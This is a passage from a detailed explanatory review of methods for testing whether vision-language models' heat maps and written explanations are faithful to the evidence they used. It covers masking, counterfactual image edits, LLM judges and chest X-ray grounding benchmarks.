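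The amount of redundancy also depends on the scale. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.05 with neither input, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.9994 with both. In probabilities, the interaction is 0.9994 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.05, or about −0.75, which looks like strong redundancy. In log-odds, the scale that Hasić and colleagues use, the interaction is zero because each input adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. Probabilities are better for testing whether the answer needed an input, and log-odds for testing whether the input contributed.

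### What does a null result show?

If hiding the racket doesn't change the answer, this shows only that the racket was not necessary given the rest of the input. The model may still have used it. In the log-odds example, both inputs raised the probability of "yes", yet the model would have given the same answer if either one had been removed.

A small drop in accuracy when the image is removed shows that the model can usually manage without the image, not that it ignored the image when it had one. *SurgCheck* goes beyond this evidence when it concludes from such a drop that language shortcuts largely drive the model's performance on questions about surgical actions. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also compares answers with and without the image, but treats the result as a proxy, because the output alone doesn't show what a model relied on when the image was present.

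Hiding the racket, the caption and then both narrows down the possibilities:

| Racket hidden | Caption hidden | Both hidden | What the answers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Either was enough, and the answer needed at least one |
| Yes | No | No | The answer needed the caption but not the racket |
| No | Yes | No | The answer needed the racket but not the caption |
| No | No | No | The answer needed both |
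| Yes | Yes | Yes | The answer needed neither |

Even the first row doesn't show that the model used the racket in the original run. The model may use the racket only as a fallback when the caption is missing.

If hiding an object lowers the answer's log-odds while the caption is still in place, that is better evidence that the model used the object, provided that random masks don't cause a similar fall. In Lan and colleagues' tests, hiding the object reduced the models' preference for "yes" even though the answer often stayed the same. This supports the claim that the object contributed to the answer, but not that it was necessary.

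Replacing the evidence with something that contradicts it can also show whether the model uses that part of the image. A researcher could turn the racket into a fishing rod and leave the caption unchanged. If the answer changes to "no", the model was using the image despite the caption, but this doesn't prove that the racket supported the original "yes". Qwen3-VL-8B answered that an object was present in 94% of images where the object was blacked out, but in only 34% where another object replaced it. A researcher who ran only the blackout test might have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't using the image.

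## How are explanations written in words tested?

Unlike a heat map, an explanation in words doesn't identify which patches of the image to hide, so a researcher has to pick the cited fact out of the text, find it in the image and change it there. In the first section's example, a model cited a racket's strings as the reason for its answer. A mask usually hides too much for this kind of test. A grey square over the strings would also cover their colour and part of the frame, which the model didn't cite.

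A written explanation can also misdescribe the image, which a heat map can't do. *Believing Without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) checks for this by having a language model turn the explanation into yes/no questions about the image, which a VLM then answers. The score is the share answered "yes". In one example, a model answers "noon" and wrongly claims that the shadows show the sun at its peak. In a user study, people who couldn't see the images judged whether the model's answers were right. They were 11.1 percentage points more accurate when they saw this score combined with another for how well the explanation ruled out other answers.

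An explanation can describe an image correctly and still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, the racket in an image may have strings even if the model didn't rely on them. Testing whether it did requires changing the strings and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### From a sentence to an edited image

Ding and colleagues automate this in Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT). In the version of September 2026, the test has five steps:

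1. Ask the model the question and then, in the same conversation, the reason for its answer.
2. Have a language model extract the visual facts that the explanation cites. These can be attributes, such as the oval shape of a ball, or whole objects. EDCT uses at most two per explanation.
3. Have the language model write an instruction for changing each fact, and have an image editor carry it out. The second edit builds on the first.
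4. Check that each edit changed the right part of the image.
5. Show the model the edited image, ask for an answer and a reason again, and have a language model judge both.

In the racket example, the editor replaces the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's. The model fails the test because it gives the same answer as before and its explanation still cites the strings.

In step 5, the model gets only the edited image and the question, without its earlier reasoning, because models tend to continue from what they have already written. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests what happens when researchers swap the image at the point where a model writes that it will check the image again. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. When a user asked the models to look again, accuracy returned almost to its original level, so the models could use the new image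 but hadn't really checked it.

For step 4, EDCT outlines the target object with a detector and a segmentation model. It then aligns the two images, since editors sometimes shift the whole picture slightly, and marks every pixel that changed noticeably in colour or structure. If M is the outlined region, the edit passes when

$$\frac{\text{changed pixels in } M}{\text{pixels in } M} > 0.10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{changed pixels outside } M}{\text{pixels outside } M} < 0.30$$

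An edit that fails gets one retry, which rescues about a fifth of the failures. EDCT drops the rest.

These limits are loose for small objects. If a racket covers 2% of the image, an edit can pass after changing a tenth of the racket and nearly 30% of everything else, which is almost 150 times as many pixels. The check also shows only that something changed there, not whether the strings are gone. Generative editors can leave traces of an object or invent new details.

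The check seems to work better in practice than its limits suggest. Ding and colleagues had two people assess 128 edits. The automatic check agreed with one of them on 90% of the edits and with the other on 95%, while the two agreed with each other on 87%. Agreement was high partly because most edits were good. The annotators marked at least 100 and 112 of them as valid, so a check that approved every edit would have agreed with the annotators on at least 78% and 88%.

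### When the same answer is right

EDCT does not require the answer to change. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield, and the editor removes the headlights, "car" is still correct, but the new explanation must no longer cite the headlights. The image again contains redundant evidence, so a test that required a new answer after every edit would penalise correct answers.

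The judge therefore gives two scores of 0 or 1 after each edit. Answer consistency (AC) is 1 if the new answer fits the edited scene, and explanation faithfulness (EF) is 1 if the new explanation cites only evidence that is still valid. With k edits, the overall score is

$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{AC}_i \times \text{EF}_i$$

where CCS stands for counterfactual consistency score. The table gives some invented responses, assuming that each edit changed nothing else.

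| Edit | New answer and reason | AC | EF | Score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red traffic light turned green | "Stop", because the light is red | 0 | 0 | 0 | The model ignored the light or misread it |
| Red traffic light turned green | "Go", because the light is green | 1 | 1 | 1 | The original answer depended on the light |
| Headlights removed | "Car", because of the headlights | 1 | 0 | 0 | The new explanation is false |
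| Headlights removed | "Car", because of the tyres | 1 | 1 | 1 | The original answer did not need the headlights |

The second and fourth responses both get full marks, but the second supports the claim that the answer needed the cited evidence, while the fourth counts against it. Making that claim with high confidence requires knowing whether the answer changed, which the CCS doesn't show.

A failure is also ambiguous. In the racket example, the model may have used the strings the first time, then recognised the edited racket by its outline and cited strings out of habit. Or it may not have noticed the edit. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model either misunderstood the image or relied on prior expectations. In a test on 48 driving images, Qwen3-VL-8B counted a vehicle's axles correctly 69.0% of the time in the originals but only 34.5% of the time after editing, so some EDCT failures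 are probably perception errors. Editing an object that the explanation didn't cite would help to distinguish these errors from explanations given out of habit, but the published scores include no such control.

Ding and colleagues treat a failure as behavioural evidence of a faithfulness gap. They take a pass to show only that the edits they tried revealed no inconsistency, not to prove that the explanation is faithful.

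### What the scores show

Ding and colleagues tested six VLMs on 300 image-question pairs: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about spatial relationships. The AC and EF columns show scores after one edit, and the last column covers all edits.

| Model | AC | EF | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
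| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Even the best model failed about 40% of the time. Every model's overall score is close to its explanation score, so explanations largely determine the result. After one edit, at least 16% of Gemma3-27B's responses gave an acceptable answer with an explanation that no longer fitted the image.

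These figures don't show how often explanations fail in ordinary use, because Ding and colleagues picked questions that were sensitive to edits. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. Scores also varied a good deal by type of question, and every model did worst on spatial relationships, scoring between 0.22 and 0.43.

Small differences between models' scores mean little because scores vary between runs. Over five runs of the whole test, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.578 with a standard deviation of 0.036, about as large as the gap between the two Qwen models.

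Replacing the judge model changed Gemini's score more than switching image editors did. When Ding and colleagues replaced Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 with one editor and from 0.60 to 0.54 with the other. These drops are up to half of the gap between the best and worst models in the table. Switching editors changed the score by only 0.01. But the judge model also extracts the cited facts, so GPT-5.2 may have judged more strictly, or it may have picked facts that were harder to handle.

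### Planted cues, missing objects and masked regions

Another test adds a cue to the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the cue's influence. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) alters the text or the image in questions about chest X-rays. It scores the model's written reasoning on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (roughly, whether the reasoning identifies what influenced the answer) and how appropriate its tone of confidence is.

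Four radiologists also scored explanations, which gives some idea of how far to trust the automatic scores. Agreement between the radiologists' scores and the automatic ones, measured by a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. Ignoring ties, the automatic scores ranked about 84%, 69% and 55% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the radiologists did. The last figure is barely above the 50% expected by chance, but it is within the range of agreement among the radiologists themselves, so the tone of an explanation may be hard to grade.

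Moll and colleagues found that, across six VLMs, proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open-source models scored 1.4%, although some open-source models matched the proprietary ones on accuracy. Fidelity scores were closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. A hospital that compared these models by accuracy alone would miss the difference in attribution, and even 25.0% is low. The study also found that an explanation can mention a planted cue without being grounded in the image, and that cues in the text shifted explanations more than cues in the image did.

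In the TU Wien diploma thesis *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models*, Süss (2026) instead uses an automated pipeline to erase a whole object from a picture, creating a matched pair of images. Süss tested seven VLMs on SNLI-VE, a task in which a model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, and found that their explanations were often but not always faithful. This result is more favourable than EDCT's, but the tasks and scores differ too much for a direct comparison.

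The thesis adapts two tests from research on text. The older one, by Atanasova and colleagues (2023), inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation is unfaithful. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire input as its explanation. The test also counts only changes in the answer, so it misses large changes in probability that leave the answer the same.

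Their remedy measures how far each inserted word moves the model's probabilities:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\big|p_{\text{before}}(y) - p_{\text{after}}(y)\big|$$

They then calculate the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. The correlation is high only if the explanation mentions words that matter and leaves out words that don't. The choice of test can change the conclusion, as these results for Llama 2 70B show.

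| Task | Influential words left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (how two sentences relate) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the older test and worst on the newer one, probably because its explanations repeat much of the input and so mention nearly everything.

Süss also found that explanations were more faithful when the model answered before explaining. This may not hold for other tasks. In Siegel and colleagues' results, answering first gave a higher correlation on e-SNLI but a lower one on ComVE for all three sizes of Llama 2.

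The Peek-a-Boo masking study by Chaturvedi and colleagues compares the model's reasoning step by step, as well as its answers. The similarity cut-off is looser for reasoning steps (0.80) than for answers (0.90). The regions used for masking come from the dataset's annotations, not the model's explanation, so the test shows whether the reasoning depends on what people marked as relevant. It doesn't directly test the reasons the model gave.

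The two open models in the study show the same pattern as the closed ones discussed earlier.

| Open model | Answer flips, relevant region | Answer flips, random region | Reasoning disrupted, relevant region | Reasoning disrupted, random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 85.7% | 75.5% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 75.7% | 55.4% | 93.7% | 93.7% |

A single changed step is enough for a response to count as disrupted, so almost every response can qualify even without masking. If a response has 12 steps, and each has a 20% chance of falling below 0.80 just because the model words it differently, 93% of responses would count as disrupted without any masking. The reasoning also involved some random sampling, so two runs on the same image would differ. A more informative measure would be the share of steps that change under masking, minus the share that change between two unmasked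 runs.

The study also gives an example of why edits suit written explanations better than masks. In one advertisement, a boy on a sofa looks at a panda that is using a laptop. With the panda blacked out, a model mistook the black rectangle for a television and concluded that the boy was watching it. Its reasoning changed largely because the mask had added something new to explain.

### Is this only self-consistency?

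Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests of this kind don't measure faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs before and after a change to its input, which shows only whether the outputs are consistent with each other. A model could produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, and the two could still agree, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The paper is about text-only models, but the argument applies equally to VLMs.

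Some evidence suggests that VLMs use their inputs differently for answers and explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, used Shapley values to estimate how much the image and the text each contributed in four VLMs. On VQA, a set of questions about photographs, the text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contribution to the answers. When the models explained their answers, the image's share was 1 to 30 percentage points higher across the tasks tested. A model that answers mainly from the question and then uses the image to find a reason could do well on EDCT's explanation score, because its explanations would follow each edit even if its answers never depended on the edited evidence.

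The objection is correct about the model's internal reasoning. It is weaker against the narrower claim that perturbation checks test, which is that the answer depended on the cited evidence. EDCT comes close to testing this claim when an edit should change the answer. But its overall score mostly reflects whether the new explanation fits the new image, and to that extent the objection holds.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test the faithfulness tests themselves. They alter what a language model treats as true, so that they know which explanation is faithful. For example, they make one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the first model, a good test should score an explanation that cites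 Berlin above one that cites London. All seven tests they tried, including the word-insertion test, often failed to beat chance. They did not try EDCT and used text-only models, so this isn't direct evidence against image edits, but it is a reason not to assume that a plausible test of faithfulness works. Tests that gave a continuous score did better than those that gave a yes or no, which is another reason to record probabilities where possible.

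### Can a model be the judge?

Free-form answers are hard to compare, as the "coucal" example showed, and Parcalabescu and Frank argue that even people can't always tell whether a model meant the same thing twice. The older tests they applied to free-form questions gave scores of 0% or 100%. EDCT uses a language model to make such judgments, so its results depend on how accurate that model is.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 models as judges. Each judge saw an image, a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The study kept the answer fixed and varied the explanation that came with it.

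| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as arguments designed to persuade. Explanations made the judges more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike, without clearly affecting their ability to tell them apart. Cai and colleagues separate these effects with two measures from signal detection theory:

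$$c = \frac{1}{2}\big[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\big], \qquad d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}})$$

R<sub>wrong</sub> and R<sub>right</sub> are the rejection rates for wrong and right answers, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower c means a more lenient judge, and a higher d′ means one that better distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. With a plain justification, c fell by 0.39 on average while d′ barely changed. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would have missed most of the problem. But two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

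These judges rated whether answers were correct, not whether explanations were faithful, and they had no reference answer. EDCT's judge has an advantage because its prompt includes the edit instructions. If the edit replaces the strings with a solid surface, the judge can easily catch an explanation that still cites strings, however fluent it is. But the prompt describes the edited scene only in words, so when an answer stays the same because of other evidence, such as a car's tyres, the judge can't check whether the tyres are in the picture. A plausible explanation is most likely to sway the judge in these cases, which would make models look more faithful than they are.

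Human checks of EDCT's automatic judge are fairly reassuring. Two annotators scored the same 100 responses and agreed on 88, and the judge matched their shared verdict on 83 of those 88 (94%). That figure leaves out the 12 responses on which the annotators disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. The check also covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses with Qwen3-235B as the judge, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2's lower scores were more accurate or less accurate.

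Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a text-only model's answer, and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Simple pattern matching found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases, and adding a panel of three language models raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which was asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%. Unlike Claude, the panel method accepted a passing mention. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Claude's judgments. The same problem arises for EDCT's judge when an explanation mentions an altered feature without clearly relying on it.

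Better prompts help somewhat. Cai and colleagues found that telling judges to be conservative raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to judging with explanations alone, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. The effect varied between judges, and the conservative instruction made one of them slightly worse. For EDCT, a simple precaution would be to have the judge score the new answer before it sees the new explanation. Young recommends using several judges and reporting the range of their scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that would mean reporting "0.53 to 0.61" instead of "0.60".

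## Do explanation methods find the evidence when it is known?

One way to test an explanation method is to use images for which the right explanation is already known. Chest X-rays seem ideal because radiologists have drawn boxes around the abnormalities in thousands of them. The usual test measures how well a heat map overlaps with these boxes. *XBench* (2025) does this for seven models that match images with text, across 36 findings and 12,601 cases.

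But a box shows where the finding is, which may not be what the model used. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung. It was right on 93.3% of test images. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, so nearly all the training images with a drain also showed a pneumothorax. When the researchers edited out the pneumothorax and left the drain in place, accuracy was only 17.9%. A faithful map for this classifier would often highlight the drain, so it would score badly against a radiologist's box around the pneumothorax.

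A model's answer can also depend on the boxed region in one dataset but not in another. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested CheXagent, a VLM built for chest X-rays, by hiding either the region a radiologist had boxed or a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the boxed region lowered the answer's margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random one. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, which was not clearly above zero.

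### Three filters

Xiong and colleagues try to solve this problem by checking, for each model and image, that the answer needed the boxed region. Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, starts with 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" A question has to pass three filters:

1. The model answers correctly.
2. Its answer flips when the editor RadEdit removes the finding from the boxed region.
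3. Its answer stays the same when RadEdit edits only the background, once to remove that finding and once to remove any abnormality.

The second filter tests necessity. The third removes answers that change after almost any edit or that depend on something outside the box, such as a drain.

All the questions are about abnormalities that are present, so the right answer is always "yes". A model that answers "yes" to everything would pass the first and third filters but fail the second. Gemma3-4B seems to come close to doing this. When asked for a direct answer, it was right on 84.7% of questions from the ImaGenome dataset, but only 3.0% passed all three filters.

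Xiong and colleagues ran the filters on six open models, first asking for a direct answer and then for step-by-step reasoning. Only about 5% of the cases passed, leaving 3,940 samples, of which 1,880 are direct answers and 2,060 are step-by-step ones. Each sample is a question paired with a model and a way of answering, so the same X-ray can appear several times. Two medical models, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma1.5-4B, supply 53% of the samples.

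According to Xiong and colleagues, the filters remove answers that were correct for the wrong reasons. The filters probably also remove many that were correct for good reasons, because redundant evidence or a failed edit can keep an answer from flipping. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026), two readers judged edits without knowing which editor had made them, and only 197 of RadEdit's 240 edits (82.1%) were valid. This is a rough guide to how often edits fail, because the study introduces a rival editor and asked for findings to be added as well as removed.

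An edit that leaves traces of the finding mostly just removes a sample from the benchmark, because the model's answer stays "yes". Unwanted changes are more harmful, since they can flip the answer for the wrong reason. RadEdit can alter the area outside its editing mask unless a second mask protects it, and Pérez-García and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out unwanted changes. The third filter helps with changes to the background, because an answer that stays the same after two edits to the whole background is unlikely to flip after a slight change there. But it doesn't protect against unwanted changes inside the box, such as the loss of part of a drain that crosses it.

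Repeating the filters with a different editor would be a useful check. In their study of everyday scenes, Wen and colleagues removed objects again with a very different image generator and still found a gap between models and people.

### How the methods scored

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods and their own, MedFocus. They turned each heat map into boxes and compared the marked area M with the expert's area E:

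$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|E \cup M|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|E|}$$

The table shows average percentages for direct answers. Intersection over union (IoU) is 100% for a perfect match. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the expert's boxes, and recall is the share of the expert's boxes that the method marked.

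| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDr-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.28 | 14.86 | 33.02 | 64.65 | 80.06 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 7.73 | 22.73 | 39.25 | 99.90 |
| Prompting with MedSAM | 37.62 | 8.33 | 21.76 | 46.62 | 74.64 |
| GradCAM | 34.47 | 8.53 | 20.33 | 44.81 | 80.62 |
| GradCAM++ | 30.54 | 7.40 | 18.28 | 44.40 | 65.42 |
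| Occlusion | 22.16 | 13.62 | 20.56 | 60.25 | 36.72 |
| RISE | 19.17 | 10.14 | 16.80 | 50.35 | 24.18 |
| Single attention head | 15.87 | 6.93 | 14.33 | 48.17 | 19.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 9.38 | 13.06 | 46.39 | 13.45 |
| Prompting | 8.24 | 2.45 | 7.55 | 15.24 | 17.73 |
| Relevance propagation | 5.67 | 1.93 | 4.12 | 22.61 | 6.84 |
| Attention rollout | 2.70 | 0.70 | 2.77 | 12.70 | 3.30 |

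On ImaGenome, gradient-weighted attention has 99.90% recall but only 39.25% precision because it marks nearly the whole image. Its score makes it look like the best of the earlier methods there, but mostly reflects the size of the expert's boxes, which must cover roughly 39% of the average image on ImaGenome, 23% on PadChest-GR and 8% on VinDr-CXR.

On ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, none of the other ten earlier methods did better than the baseline of marking almost everything. On VinDr-CXR, five of them did, and occlusion did best.

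### How MedFocus works

MedFocus works from a list of 11 anatomical regions, including each lung, the outline of the heart and the collarbones. To find them in a patient's X-ray, it starts from a normal X-ray in which the regions are already outlined and works out how to rearrange its brightness to resemble the patient's image. This is a form of optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move material from one arrangement to another:

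$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^{\,2}\,P_{ij} + \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, b) + \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, b')\big]$$

P<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i of the normal X-ray to pixel j of the patient's, and d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between the two pixels. The amounts leaving the normal X-ray's pixels are r, and the amounts reaching the patient's are s. Disease can add or remove bright areas, so r and s may differ from the actual brightness, b and b′, but the Kullback–Leibler terms, weighted by λ, penalise these differences. The pixels that receive most of the brightness from the normal left lung, for example, are labelled as the patient's left lung, and the segmentation model MedSAM tidies the outline.

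MedFocus then masks each region in turn, along with four left-and-right pairs such as both lungs, and picks the region or pair that causes the largest summed drop in log-probability. If none passes the 0.75 threshold, it returns the whole image. The process takes 1.65 seconds per sample, compared with 2.64 for occlusion and 0.53 for GradCAM.

### Is the comparison fair?

MedFocus has a large advantage on ImaGenome because of how that dataset marks evidence. In *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning* (Wu, Agu and colleagues, 2021), the boxes mark anatomical regions rather than individual findings. If a report mentions an opacity in the right lung, the box covers the right lung. MedFocus takes its 11 regions from this dataset, so it often only has to pick the right one, while the other methods have to find the region without such a list.

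Always marking both lungs might also score well, because the expert boxes cover lung in 767 of the 804 ImaGenome samples with direct answers. MedFocus included the left lung in 75% of its explanations and the right lung in 74%. Xiong and colleagues don't report this baseline's score, which would show how much the masking adds. MedFocus also gets some credit when it finds nothing, because it then returns the whole image, which has an IoU equal to the fraction of the image the expert boxes cover.

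VinDr-CXR is a harder test because radiologists drew a box around each local finding (*VinDr-CXR*, 2020). MedFocus scored only slightly higher than occlusion on it (14.86% against 13.62%), and its precision was lower (16.00% against 22.13%). About five sixths of the area MedFocus marked was outside the radiologists' boxes. If the evidence is a small nodule, MedFocus can at best identify the lung that contains it.

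RadEdit edits all the boxes for a finding together, so the filters do not keep only cases with a single necessary region, which would suit a method that hides one region at a time. On ImaGenome, findings that spanned more than two regions made up 27.8% of the original questions but 44.7% of the retained samples. Larger edits may be more likely to flip an answer. If so, the benchmark is weighted towards widespread disease, which suits a method that usually answers "lungs".

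The filters also resemble MedFocus because both look for regions that change the output when altered. This is fair in itself, since a method meant to show what an answer depended on should find such regions. Occlusion and RISE also alter the image, but in patches of 8 by 8 pixels, 784 per image. Hiding one small patch of a diseased lung leaves most of the disease visible. RISE also had only 64 random masks to estimate all 784 scores, so its result here is weak evidence of how well it could do.

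The standard procedure for turning maps into boxes can also lower scores. It keeps the top 10% of each map's non-zero values and draws boxes around the clusters. If those boxes covered only a tenth of the image, even a perfect map could score no more than about 26% on an ImaGenome image where the expert's boxes cover 39%. This probably explains why occlusion's precision on ImaGenome was nearly as high as MedFocus's but its recall was less than half as high.

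Xiong and colleagues checked this by tuning the cutoff for three methods on 144 separate PadChest-GR questions. The table shows the average IoU across all three datasets.

| Method | Fixed cutoff | Tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 14.01 | 25.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.24 | 26.40 |
| Occlusion | 20.41 | 25.84 |
| MedFocus | 37.93 (no cutoff) | – |

Occlusion is clearly ahead of the other two earlier methods with the fixed cutoff, but the three are almost level with tuned cutoffs. The ranking of the earlier methods therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, while MedFocus leads them in both cases. The tuning was limited, however, because each method used a single cutoff per model for datasets with very different box sizes. The tuned scores are also only about level with the 26.3% average that gradient-weighted attention reached by marking nearly everything.

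The six models are small by current standards, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and it is hard to predict how larger ones would do. Xiong and colleagues say that MedFocus generally scored higher on larger models in the same family, but on ImaGenome its IoU fell from 49.60% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 48.10% with the 7B version. They also shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have erased some small findings. Attention and gradient methods can't be used on closed models because they need access to a model's internal values.

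### Step-by-step answers

Most of the earlier methods did worse when the models reasoned before answering. On ImaGenome, for example, GradCAM++ fell from 30.54% to 23.70%, while MedFocus fell only from 54.28% to 52.95%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that MedFocus is robust to step-by-step reasoning.

On VinDr-CXR, MedFocus's IoU fell for all six models, and the average dropped from 14.86% to about 10.4%. This may be partly because different questions passed the filters in the two modes.

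Another likely reason is that the filters check whether the region was necessary for the final "yes", while every method was explaining the whole response. A model that describes both lungs before it mentions a nodule needs both lungs to produce that description. MedFocus chose broader evidence in this mode, and included the left lung in 80% of its VinDr-CXR explanations, up from 59%. Scoring only the final answer wouldn't fully solve this, because the fixed reasoning could already reveal the answer.

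### Other tests

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested heat maps without relying on experts' boxes. They hid each patch of a chest X-ray in turn, recorded how much the answer's margin changed, and compared these changes with the model's attention. On PadChest, the rank correlation was −0.098 for MedGemma-4B and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. On VinDr-CXR, the correlation for MedGemma-4B was 0.061. LLaVA-RAD had a correlation of 0.137 on PadChest, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

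Hiding one patch at a time misses redundant evidence, so these effects are also an imperfect reference. But MedGround-Bench has quite different weaknesses, and attention identified the evidence poorly in both studies. Attention's poor performance is therefore less likely to be a result of how either test was built.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also argue that their measures can identify a good map, because maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed. The contrast with MedGemma is weaker than they suggest, because the highest point of the map fell inside the radiologist's outline 37.5% of the time for one of these classifiers and 39.7% of the time for gradient-based maps from one version of MedGemma.

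No test of explanation methods outside medicine seems to use filters like these. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) uses everyday photographs. GPT-4o wrote a question about one object in each photograph, and that object's box served as the correct explanation. As with the tennis racket, a model might answer such a question without using the object.

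*VisualFLIP* (2026) comes closer by making small edits to the evidence a task depends on, so that the right answer changes to a definite new one. It rejects images for which no such edit exists. It tests models' answers, not explanations of them, but researchers could reuse its image pairs. If they kept the pairs for which a model's answer changed to match the edit, and added a background edit as a control, they would have something like MedGround-Bench for other kinds of images.

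No reply to MedGround-Bench appears to have been published yet. In their work on audio and video, Yan and colleagues use masking as their main test and report agreement with human annotations separately, so they don't have to treat those annotations as the truth about a model. They cite a finding that video models' sensitivity to removed frames is only weakly related to the evidence people mark.
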